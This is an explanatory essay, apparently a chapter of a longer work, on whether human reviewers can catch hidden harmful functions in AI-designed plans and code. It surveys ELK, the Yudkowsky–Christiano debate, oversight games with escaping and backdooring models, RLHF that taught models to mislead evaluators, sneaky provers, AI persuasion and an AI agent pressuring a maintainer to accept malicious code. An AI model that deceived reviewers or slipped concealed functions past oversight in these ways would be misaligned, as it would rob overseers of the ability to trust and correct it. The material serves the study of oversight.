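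A conditional effect may depend on a second substance. Terfenadine, an allergy drug that went on sale in the United States in 1985, was safe for most people because the liver quickly converted it into another substance. Some other medicines blocked that conversion, and terfenadine could then build up and cause dangerous heart rhythms. Its manufacturer withdrew it in the late 1990s. Drug developers now routinely check for this kind of interaction, so a condition can become a standard test once somebody has thought of it. But trials often exclude pregnant women and people with serious additional illnesses, and a trial that excludes them can't reveal an effect that occurs only in those groups, however many people take part.

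Some effects appear long after a trial would have ended. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, who had fallen ill between the ages of 15 and 22. The pattern was easier to notice because the cancer was so rare in young women. If the drug had slightly raised the rate of a common disease instead, doctors would have had much more trouble linking the disease to the drug.

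Nobody designed these drugs to pass their tests and cause harm later. But if developers trained an AI designer on trial results, harms that appeared after the trials would not count against its designs. Monitoring after approval can catch some of these harms. Doctors can stop prescribing a pill, but they may be unable to reverse a gene therapy that permanently alters a patient's cells. For some of these therapies, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends following patients for up to 15 years.

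## Can a reviewer tell what a plan will do?

A plan, meaning a list of steps for people or machines to carry out, often isn't tried on a small scale first, the way a new drug can be given to six people before a million take it. A plan usually runs once, and its steps are complete by the time anyone sees its full effects. The people it affects also respond to it, so records of their past behavior are a poor guide to what they will do. Steps that are harmless individually can also do damage in combination.

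### A plan whose every step passes

Suppose the city asks its AI system for a plan to cut the cost of road repairs. Twelve local firms now compete for contracts worth about $1 million each. Under the plan, the city will combine the contracts into bundles of ten, because large jobs cost less per mile. Each winning firm will deposit 20 percent of the contract's value, which the city keeps if the firm abandons the work. Contracts will run for five years instead of one, and the firms will charge less in return.

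A different department reviews each step. The engineers confirm that bundling saves money. The lawyers confirm that the 20 percent deposit protects the city and that all twelve firms could raise it for a $1 million contract. The accountants confirm that the discount is real. But the deposit on a $10 million bundle is $2 million, and only two of the firms can raise that much. The other ten get no city work for five years and close or move away. Prices fall at first, as promised, but when the contracts expire, the two remaining firms can set their own prices.

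If the designer chose the plan's steps to put two particular firms in control, the plan has a concealed function, even though it contains no trigger and anyone can read every word of it. A well-meaning consultant could have written the same plan by mistake.

A reviewer who considered the bundles and the deposit together would probably catch this. Three steps make only three pairs, but a plan with 40 steps has 780 pairs, 9,880 groups of three and about a trillion combinations of any size. Most won't interact, but finding the ones that do requires facts that aren't in the plan, such as how much cash each firm has. Separate answers from an AI system can combine in the same way.

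A pilot might not help either. If the city tried the plan in one district out of ten, the small firms could survive on work from the other nine, so the pilot would show lower prices and no closures. One advantage plans have over chips is that people can stop a plan halfway, but this helps only if the damage becomes visible while they can still undo it.

### The guarded vault

The city would judge its plan by something it can see, such as the cost of repairs. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examine what can go wrong when an AI system searches for plans that look good by such a measure.

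"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system runs it. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after any given sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

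People can follow some of these sequences, but others are far too complicated, and people can judge those only by the video. One sequence might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it. Both produce the same video and get the same rating, so nothing in the search favors the first.

The owner could install more cameras, some to watch the others. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools every camera. They also think it would be dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

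One proposal is to get the truth from the system itself. If the system correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera, its calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. The owner could train an extra component, called the reporter, to answer questions from those calculations, such as whether the diamond is still there. Training the reporter is a form of the informed oversight problem, because the owner can reward correct answers only where people already know them.

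Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out into human terms. If the system keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the building. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, so it will report that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering would fool a person.

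Human mistakes in the training labels would lead training to favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people label 10,000 cases and get 20 wrong, the simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the translator matches only 9,980. Even without mistakes, Christiano, Cotra and Xu say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. They deliberately look for ways a method could fail, and don't claim that this failure is likely.

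*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its original report, proposes another approach, which is to flag cases where the system has an unusual reason for predicting that a diamond will be visible. Such an alarm could warn the owner without explaining the plan. But an effective new way of protecting the diamond would also be unusual, so the owner would still have to decide which alarms to ignore.

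### Is checking easier than producing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people can't generally judge plans they couldn't have devised. A powerful AI system considers options that people would never think of, and its output acts on a world they only partly understand. If its plan achieves something people couldn't, the plan probably relies on facts they don't know, so they can't work out everything it will do. He concludes that if an output is powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI, people can't check it well enough to approve it safely.

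Yudkowsky compares a person reviewing a superhuman AI's design to someone in the thirteenth century who is shown the design of an air conditioner. The thirteenth-century reader could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they don't know.

But they could build one and feel the cold air, so the example is more persuasive about plans that run once than about machines people can try out. Even a trial might not reveal a side effect. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because the chemicals were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974, when people had understood refrigeration very well for decades, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first warned that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer.

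Knowing all the effects of a plan is a very high standard, which nobody meets even for their own plans. Reviewers normally try to establish that serious harm is unlikely. That is often good enough when nobody has selected the effects that reviewers can't see, but a designer trying to get something past them would have selected those effects.

Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field of research and development. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, relied on the same principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) and thought it applied to alignment research too.

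Christiano also rejects the assumption that a single AI output has to save the world. AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, which people might check separately. The road-repair plan shows a limit of separate checks, because each department checked its own step correctly. Christiano also suggests training AI systems to raise compelling objections to one another's proposals, but Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable systems to cooperate against people.

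The two disagree less about the hardest cases than this exchange suggests. At the end of his reply, Christiano lists several difficulties, including an AI system that tampers with sensors by exploiting facts unfamiliar to people. He accepts that people might not recognise the tampering even after studying the proposed actions for a very long time.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth raises a different objection in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He thinks most things in his house, such as a desk and chair that slowly make his neck sore, are bad in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate work to AI.

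*Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* describes a portable air conditioner that customers rated 4.7 out of 5. It cools some of the air it takes from the room and blows the rest, now hot, out of the window through a single hose, which is clearly visible in the product photograph. Outdoor air then leaks in to replace the air blown out, which partly undoes the cooling.

Experts may not agree on how serious such a flaw is. When Wentworth and Christiano discussed it, one estimate put the loss of efficiency at 20 to 30 percent, based largely on official ratings. Wentworth reported in *Preregistration* that these ratings give 80 percent of their weight to conditions in which it is only 1.6°C warmer outdoors than indoors. He also cites an estimate, derived from the same ratings, that these units have roughly no efficiency left when the difference is 8.3°C. Anyone who trusted the official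 ratings would apparently have missed much of the problem.

Several people who commented on Wentworth's 2024 essay objected that checking something can be easier than producing it without being easy. It is easier to tell whether a chair is comfortable than to make one, even if the buyer misses something. One commenter called his account of Christiano's view inaccurate. Wentworth answered that delegation is unsafe if people's survival depends on even one property they can't check.

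A plan can be much easier to check than to devise and still be too hard for reviewers to check, and recognizing this resolves a good part of the dispute. Suppose a plan takes 1,000 person-years to devise and 10 to check. Checking takes a hundredth of the work, but five reviewers would still need two years. They can rule out a concealed function only if they are able to do that checking, however much harder the plan was to devise.

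### A proof, a program and a strategy

Christiano's view fits mathematical proofs best. A proof may take years to find, but if its author writes out every step in a formal language, a computer can check it without any of the insight that produced it. Yudkowsky's worry about an unfamiliar world hardly applies, because a proof's validity depends only on the rules of logic. Wentworth's objection still partly applies, because the client may have asked for a proof of the wrong statement.

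Whether a reviewer can tell what a program will do depends on the property being checked. The city can easily check that a list of bids is in order, but it can't easily check that the program does nothing else, which is the kind of property Wentworth has in mind. Still, a program's text and inputs normally determine its output, so a reviewer can refuse any program that is too complicated to analyse.

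The road-repair strategy has no equivalent, because its effects depend on what twelve firms decide to do, and simplifying the plan wouldn't make those decisions easier to predict. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest here, but it doesn't show that ordinary plans of this kind can't be checked. An accountant who asked how many firms could afford the deposit would have found the problem in an afternoon.

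### Chess advice from liars

Chess offers a way to test whether people can judge strategies better than they can devise them. *Chess as a testing grounds for the oracle approach to AI safety* (Miller, 2021) proposes training some AI systems to give honest chess advice and others to give advice meant to make the player lose. The player wouldn't know which kind was advising them.

An organiser writing as Zane tried a version with human advisers on the online forum LessWrong and described the first game in *Deception Chess* (2023). A weak player, advised by three stronger ones, faced a computer opponent. One adviser was honest and two wanted him to lose. He knew that some of them were lying, but not which ones. All four talked online during the game, which lasted about two and a half hours.

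The player was rated roughly 850, the advisers about 1,550 and the computer probably about 1,250. On the Elo scale used in chess, a player who is 400 points weaker than their opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games. The player still won. He said that the advisers had suggested many moves he recognised as good but wouldn't have considered, and that judging moves was much easier than finding them.

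He was much worse at judging the advisers. After the game, he was 70 percent confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. This liar had given mostly good advice to build trust, intending to betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the liar never got the chance.

Two moments complicate the result. At move 21, the honest adviser recommended a queen move that chess software later showed to be a serious mistake. The trusted liar, who thought the move was good, talked the player out of it by inventing a danger to the queen that turned out to be real. Near the end, the honest adviser suggested a sacrifice he believed would lead to a simple win, but the player refused because it looked suspicious. A reviewer who expects deception may therefore reject honest advice because it is unusual, and a superhuman designer's best ideas might often be unusual.

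The second game had the opposite result. The player was new to chess, and the advisers were rated about 1,900. With time running out, one of the liars suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder, but the player took the rook and was soon checkmated. Afterwards, he said he had been sure the honest adviser was lying. The advisers had found it hard to discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general principles, and the honest one had trouble justifying his suggestions that way. The player also misunderstood the chess notation and hadn't realised that there were two liars.

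Zane organised only these two games, far too few to show how the size of the skill gap affects the result. The player also had some advantages in both. The rules of chess are known, the whole board is visible, and one adviser was honest and about as skilled as the liars. A city reviewing a superhuman plan might have no honest adviser of that ability.

### Oversight games between AI models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran far more games by using language models for both sides. A "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and then measured how well it played each role in four games.

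In debate, two models argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the Guard chose between them. In Mafia, five villagers tried to identify one secret enemy through discussion and voting. In the code game, Houdini added a backdoor to a competition program, which still had to pass its original tests but fail on an input Houdini chose. The Guard then inspected the code. In the wargame, an AI at a fictional company tried to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tried to stop it. Another language model narrated events and decided whether the AI had escaped.

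Their headline figures are for a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's:

| Game | Predicted chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoored code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks best, but a Guard that chose at random would be right half the time in debate, whereas a random player would almost never win the other games.

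These are predictions, not measured win rates. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results and extended them. They also assumed that people could use a chain of Guards. The first Guard checks a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on, and every check has to succeed. If E_G and E_H are the two sides' ratings in a particular game, the Guard's chance of winning one round is:

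p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and the Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini. The Guard then has a 50 percent chance against a Houdini 400 points more able. If that gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed about 58 percent of the time. Without the Guard's advantage, one step succeeds 9 percent of the time and two steps succeed 6 percent. A chain of reviewers can therefore help when the reviewer has an advantage in the game, and can make things worse when it doesn't. For each game, the table uses the number of steps that gives the best result.

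The backdoor prediction may be too pessimistic. In Engels and colleagues' games, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards. More capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but the working backdoors were no harder for the Guard to detect. Once every backdoor works, this can't raise the win rate any further, and the extrapolated trend lines don't include that limit. On the other hand, the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people, and the models had only been told to deceive, not trained to. All of the models were also much weaker than current ones.

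The wargame comes closest to reviewing a plan in a world that reacts, but another language model narrated that world. The narrator reused story elements, such as a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma who appeared in 12 percent of the transcripts. More capable Houdinis escaped barely more often. Engels and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models used similar strategies. The narrator may also have been unable to distinguish a brilliant plan from an ordinary one, in which case the game would not measure the ability that makes a superhuman planner dangerous.

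In all of these games, the reviewer also knew what failure would look like, whether it was checkmate, a backdoor or an escape. That removes the difficulty Wentworth describes, of not knowing what to look for. The three departments that approved the road-repair plan answered their own questions correctly, but nobody had asked them how many firms would still be able to bid.

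## Can the explanation that comes with a design win approval for a flawed one?

The departments that approved the road-repair plan might have asked better questions if the plan had come with a different summary. An AI designer will normally provide an explanation with its design, and reviewers who can't follow the whole design will rely on that explanation to decide what to check and how closely.

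Suppose the city's sorting program comes with a two-sentence note: "The program sorts the bids by swapping neighbouring bids that are in the wrong order. It reads each reference number to make sure that no bid appears twice." Both sentences are true, but the note leaves out a later step that moves the favoured bid to the front. An engineer who finds code that reads reference numbers has an innocent explanation for it.

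Such a note can mislead the engineer in four ways, even if every sentence in it is true. It can make her more confident but no more accurate, because the program now feels familiar. It can direct her attention away from the flaw, as the remark about duplicate bids does. Training may have shaped its wording to win approval, since a developer who rewards explanations that reviewers accept will get more of them, whether or not the design is sound. And a longer note could contain so many true statements that she runs out of time before reaching the important one.

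These problems need different remedies. The city could measure its engineers' unwarranted confidence by giving them programs with known flaws. An engineer can resist misdirection by reading the code before the note, and a page limit would reduce the volume of explanation. These measures would not change what training has already selected for.

### Confident programmers

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether explanations help people check code. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope that people can review a few assertions instead of a whole program. Kaufman and colleagues asked 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, to judge whether assertions written by a language model fitted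 the short functions they came with.

The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence averaged around 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. If one assertion in ten were wrong, programmers like these would accept 74 percent of the correct assertions and 51 percent of the wrong ones, so their review would reduce the error rate only from 10 percent to about 7 percent among the assertions they accepted.

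One function returned the elements two lists share, in order and without repeats. Its incorrect assertion worked for many lists but failed when a shared element appeared twice in the first list. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

Most of the assertions came with a comment in plain English. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, while others added a condition, left one out or did both. Overall, the comments didn't improve accuracy. Even exact comments didn't help significantly compared with no comment, although people spent about 20 seconds longer on them.

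Comments that left something out did the most damage. One such comment, for the function above, correctly described the result as sorted and made up of shared elements but didn't mention that repeats were forbidden. With incomplete comments, the programmers were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent with no comment, while their confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5.

The rise in confidence is better supported (p = 0.005) than the drop from 63 to 54 percent, which Kaufman and colleagues treat as anecdotal. They formally compared incomplete comments with exact ones and found that the incomplete ones reduced the odds of a right answer by 42 percent (p = 0.037). The experiment showed no overall benefit, but with only about 140 answers for each kind of comment, it could have missed an improvement of several percentage points.

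Nobody had written these comments to hide anything. A designer that chose which condition to leave out could presumably mislead people more often, but the experiment didn't test that.

Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. In 31 of 50 cases, they read the English description first and then looked in the code for confirmation. A reader who works this way has little reason to look for something the description omits. When the programmers decided that an assertion was wrong, they usually worked through a specific input on which it failed. In the main experiment, people who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who wrongly accepted one.

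The AI agents that reviewed the new version of Bun did not see the writer's reasoning. The programmers in this experiment were fastest without comments and no less accurate, so human reviewers might lose little by working the same way, at least on a first reading.

### When training rewards approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked whether this teaches a model to give correct answers or only answers that look correct.

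They compared models before and after the training on two tasks. In the first, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, the model wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted many more of the wrong answers afterward.

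| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Evaluators typically ran two or three simple tests on each program, and the faulty programs often passed them.

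But the experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories. The model in training could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and it was rewarded for answers that sounded right.

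Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version that used general preferences, with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended largely on access to the full story. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't re-run the other two versions or repeat the human study.

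They still accept the general risk and note that training on users' reactions has led to manipulation in commercial systems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it too flattering and said that a new reward based on users' ratings may have contributed to the flattery.

The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does when reviewers can see the relevant facts. But a reviewer of a superhuman design may be in much the same position as the model without access to the story, able to judge how an argument sounds but not whether it is true. The comparison is imperfect, because a superhuman designer would usually have the right answer and could earn approval by giving it. Still, training that rewards only approval would not favor that answer over an equally convincing wrong one.

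Wen and colleagues also tried the kind of probe that had worked well on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, but it did no better than chance at detecting the misleading answers. The missing text may be part of the reason. A model that never saw the relevant passage may not have known its answer was wrong, and then there would have been no such knowledge for the probe to detect.

### The sneaky prover

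If training can make explanations harder to judge, it might also make them easier to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to predict which were correct. The researchers rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on data that included the latest solutions from both roles, so a trick that had fooled one verifier was less likely to fool the next.

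The aim was to satisfy two conditions:

- Completeness: the helpful prover always produces a correct solution, and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that an ideal version of the game, in which the verifier commits to its strategy first, has a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold. In their proof, the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, but real models are more limited, and training isn't guaranteed to reach the stable outcome.

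In the main study in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions much harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did judging less optimised solutions.

Over the rounds of the game, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, though they still identified a fairly high share of those as wrong. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before this training, and more of them were correct.

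The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people, who had a minute to judge each solution and worked through the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Learning should have made people better at spotting errors, so it is unlikely to explain the decline, but fatigue could.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how the errors changed between rounds. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna was 9 but gave 9 times 5 as 36. In the third round, it repeated the facts correctly but multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Both multiplications were correct, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic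 would have found nothing wrong.

A city could not simply copy this method for superhuman designs, because the training relied on problems with known answers. The gap in ability also matters. The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor and hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak for the task.

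The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained solely for right answers. They call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes to avoid it by using two models. One learns to solve problems as well as it can, and the other, the translator, learns to rewrite those solutions in a form that a weaker system can check. A translator could help reviewers follow a design, but they would also need to know that it had left nothing out.

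### Persuasion by volume

Experiments on politics and charity provide evidence about the effect of volume. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, an AI system or a human tried to change a participant's view on a British policy issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and didn't know whether they were talking to an AI or a human.

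The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved only slightly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

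The researchers then made the AI write at human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When its replies were about 55 words long and took 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points.

The restriction also cut the number of factual claims in a typical conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation, and the restriction changed length and speed together, so the study can't show exactly why the AI lost its advantage. Without the restriction, participants might have been swayed by the larger number of claims, had less chance to think of objections, or been more likely to meet the one argument that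 worked on them.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (r = 0.05). The AI needs only seconds to produce 12 claims or 37, but if a reviewer needs five minutes to check each one, 12 take an hour and 37 take just over three.

### From political opinions to technical review

These results are weak evidence about whether an AI system could talk an expert into approving a bad chip. A question about government policy often has no answer that a participant could verify in a 14-minute conversation, whereas an engineer can run the program, measure the chip or ask a colleague, and may have weeks to do it. The participants were also members of the public taking paid surveys, and they faced no consequences for forming a mistaken opinion.

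The charity experiment measured behaviour, but the stakes were still small. People decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, and AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. The experiment also didn't test whether people could find an error, because they were choosing what to support.

The policy experiments provide slight evidence that expertise helps. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But even the better-informed people were ordinary survey participants, so the difference is weak evidence about specialists. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment are closer to technical reviewers, and neither experience nor skill in Python predicted their accuracy.

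The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. That would do little to help a city that had already installed a chip or carried out a plan.

Real attempts to slip malicious code past reviewers have used social pressure as well as argument. In the xz Utils case, pressure helped the attacker gain control of the project. In July 2026, an AI agent pressed a maintainer to accept code, but the maintainer recognised it as malicious and refused. Two cases can't show how often pressure works, but in the second, the maintainer could judge the code itself without relying on what anyone claimed about it.

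### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation can also help a reviewer a great deal. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues showed people mazes and had an AI system suggest the right exit for each. When the maze was hard, people were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion if the system also highlighted its route. Checking a highlighted route is much easier than solving the maze, and a route that runs through a wall is obviously wrong.

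This may be why the comments on assertions helped so little. A programmer who reads a comment still has to work out what the assertion does and compare the two. A useful explanation of the sorting program would save the engineer some of that work. It could list every place where the program reads a reference number, and if the program was simple enough for a text search to be reliable, she could use one to confirm that the list was complete.

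In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023), Si and colleagues had people check factual claims with either search results or a language model's explanations. People with the explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Explanations that argued both for and against a claim reduced this overreliance.

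Debate develops that idea by having two advisers argue for opposite answers. In an early experiment, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that reading a short debate didn't help people answer hard questions about a text under time pressure. Later experiments allowed longer exchanges. Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, and judges who couldn't read the whole story chose the right answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate.

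In a newer experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues used claims about Covid-19 and climate change instead of stories. People's judgments of the claims were up to about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after a discussion with one.

Kirchner and colleagues point out that the debaters in the story experiments had an advantage because they had read a text that the judge had not. They could prove many points by quoting it. A superhuman designer's advantage would be its better understanding of the design, which is harder to share by quoting. The city's engineers already have the whole program but struggle to see what it does.

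### What a critic can and can't settle

A critic is an AI system that looks for faults in work and describes them to a person. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques from a language model helped people notice flaws in summaries, including summaries that other people had written to mislead. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic on programs that people had inserted bugs into. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

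Language models that check work still report faults that don't exist. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five language models more than 1,400 short programs, half of them correct, and asked whether each met its description. The models often rejected correct programs, and they made more misjudgments when also asked to explain the verdict and propose a correction. Many such objections can waste as much of a reviewer's time as too many reassurances.

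Jin and Chen suggest running the original and the proposed correction on the same tests and comparing the results. This works well for an ordinary bug, because the corrected program should pass tests that the original fails. But if a critic proposed deleting the line that favours one reference number, both versions would sort every ordinary test list correctly, so the tests would provide no evidence that the objection was right.

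A critic that has found the line can do better by giving the engineer a list containing that reference number. One run will then show that the program puts an expensive bid first, so the engineer doesn't need to trust the critic or follow its argument. Debate has the same advantage, because the side that alleges a hidden function can win by producing a single input that triggers it. The programmers who thought aloud also relied on examples that failed, but they had to find their own.

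This works only when the critic can find the trigger. Without the private key, even a very capable critic couldn't feasibly trigger the backdoors that rely on digital signatures. A critic built from the same model as the designer also shares the designer's blind spots, as Bun's AI reviewers shared the writers' blind spots.

To estimate how far to trust a critic that reports no flaws, a reviewer can plant known flaws and count how many the critic finds. Suppose it catches 80 percent of them and never raises a false alarm. If an engineer initially saw a 1 percent chance that the program was rigged, a clean report would lower that to about 0.2 percent, whereas a trillion random tests barely changed it. But the 80 percent applies to flaws that people could plant, and a superhuman designer might hide its own much better.

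## Does deriving the design again independently expose what was hidden?

A client can have someone produce the design again without seeing the original and then compare the two, whereas a critic starts from the finished design. If the city asked an unconnected supplier for a program that sorts bids by price, that supplier would have no reason to favour one particular reference number. There are three ways to produce the second design, and they expose different things.

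The city could have a new team write the program from the specification alone. The team's program will lack anything the first designer added, even if the designer's explanation was entirely false. But the city has to trust the specification, and trust that the team is competent and has no link to the first designer.

Alternatively, engineers could rebuild the program from the designer's explanation. This is easier because the explanation supplies the ideas, and the rebuilt program can expose whatever the explanation leaves out. A program rebuilt from the two-sentence note about swapping neighbouring bids would sort the bids correctly, since the note doesn't mention the step that moves the favoured bid. However, the engineers will copy any flaw that the explanation presents as a sensible choice. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed this kind of risk in Dual_EC_DRBG,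 a random-number generator in a US government standard. Whoever chose two of its constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict its output. A company that wrote its own version with the standard's constants had the same weakness.

The city could also ask several AI systems for the program and compare what they deliver. This is cheap and could reveal something an attacker had planted in one of the systems, but it relies on the systems not sharing faults or working together.

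Two programs that do the same job may look nothing alike, so the city would have to compare their outputs. Random tests won't help much, because the programs disagree only on lists that contain the trigger. Running both programs on every real list would work better. When the bidder uses the secret number, the two orders will differ, and the city can investigate before it awards the contract. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that worked this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Comparing outputs wouldn't expose a function that doesn't change them, such as one that leaks the bids to an outsider.

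### Compiling the compiler twice

Rebuilding independently works especially well against Thompson's corrupted compiler. A compiler's source code fully explains what its machine code should do, and the client wants to know whether that explanation is true. Recompiling the source code with the same compiler can't show this, because Thompson's compiler reinserted its additions every time.

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a check that Henry Spencer first suggested in 1998. It requires the suspect compiler (A), its source code (S) and a second compiler from an unrelated source (T).

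1. Compile S with A and confirm that the result is identical to A. This shows only that A can reproduce itself, which a corrupted compiler can also do.
2. Compile S with T to produce a new compiler, B. Its machine code will normally differ from A's, because T translates in its own way, but B should do what S describes.
3. Compile S with B and compare the resulting file, bit by bit, with A.

If A is clean, A and B contain different instructions but follow the same rules, so they must turn S into the same file. The first step showed that A turns S into a copy of A, so B should also produce an exact copy of A. If A contains Thompson's additions, the file B produces won't match A, because the additions are not in S and T didn't insert them.

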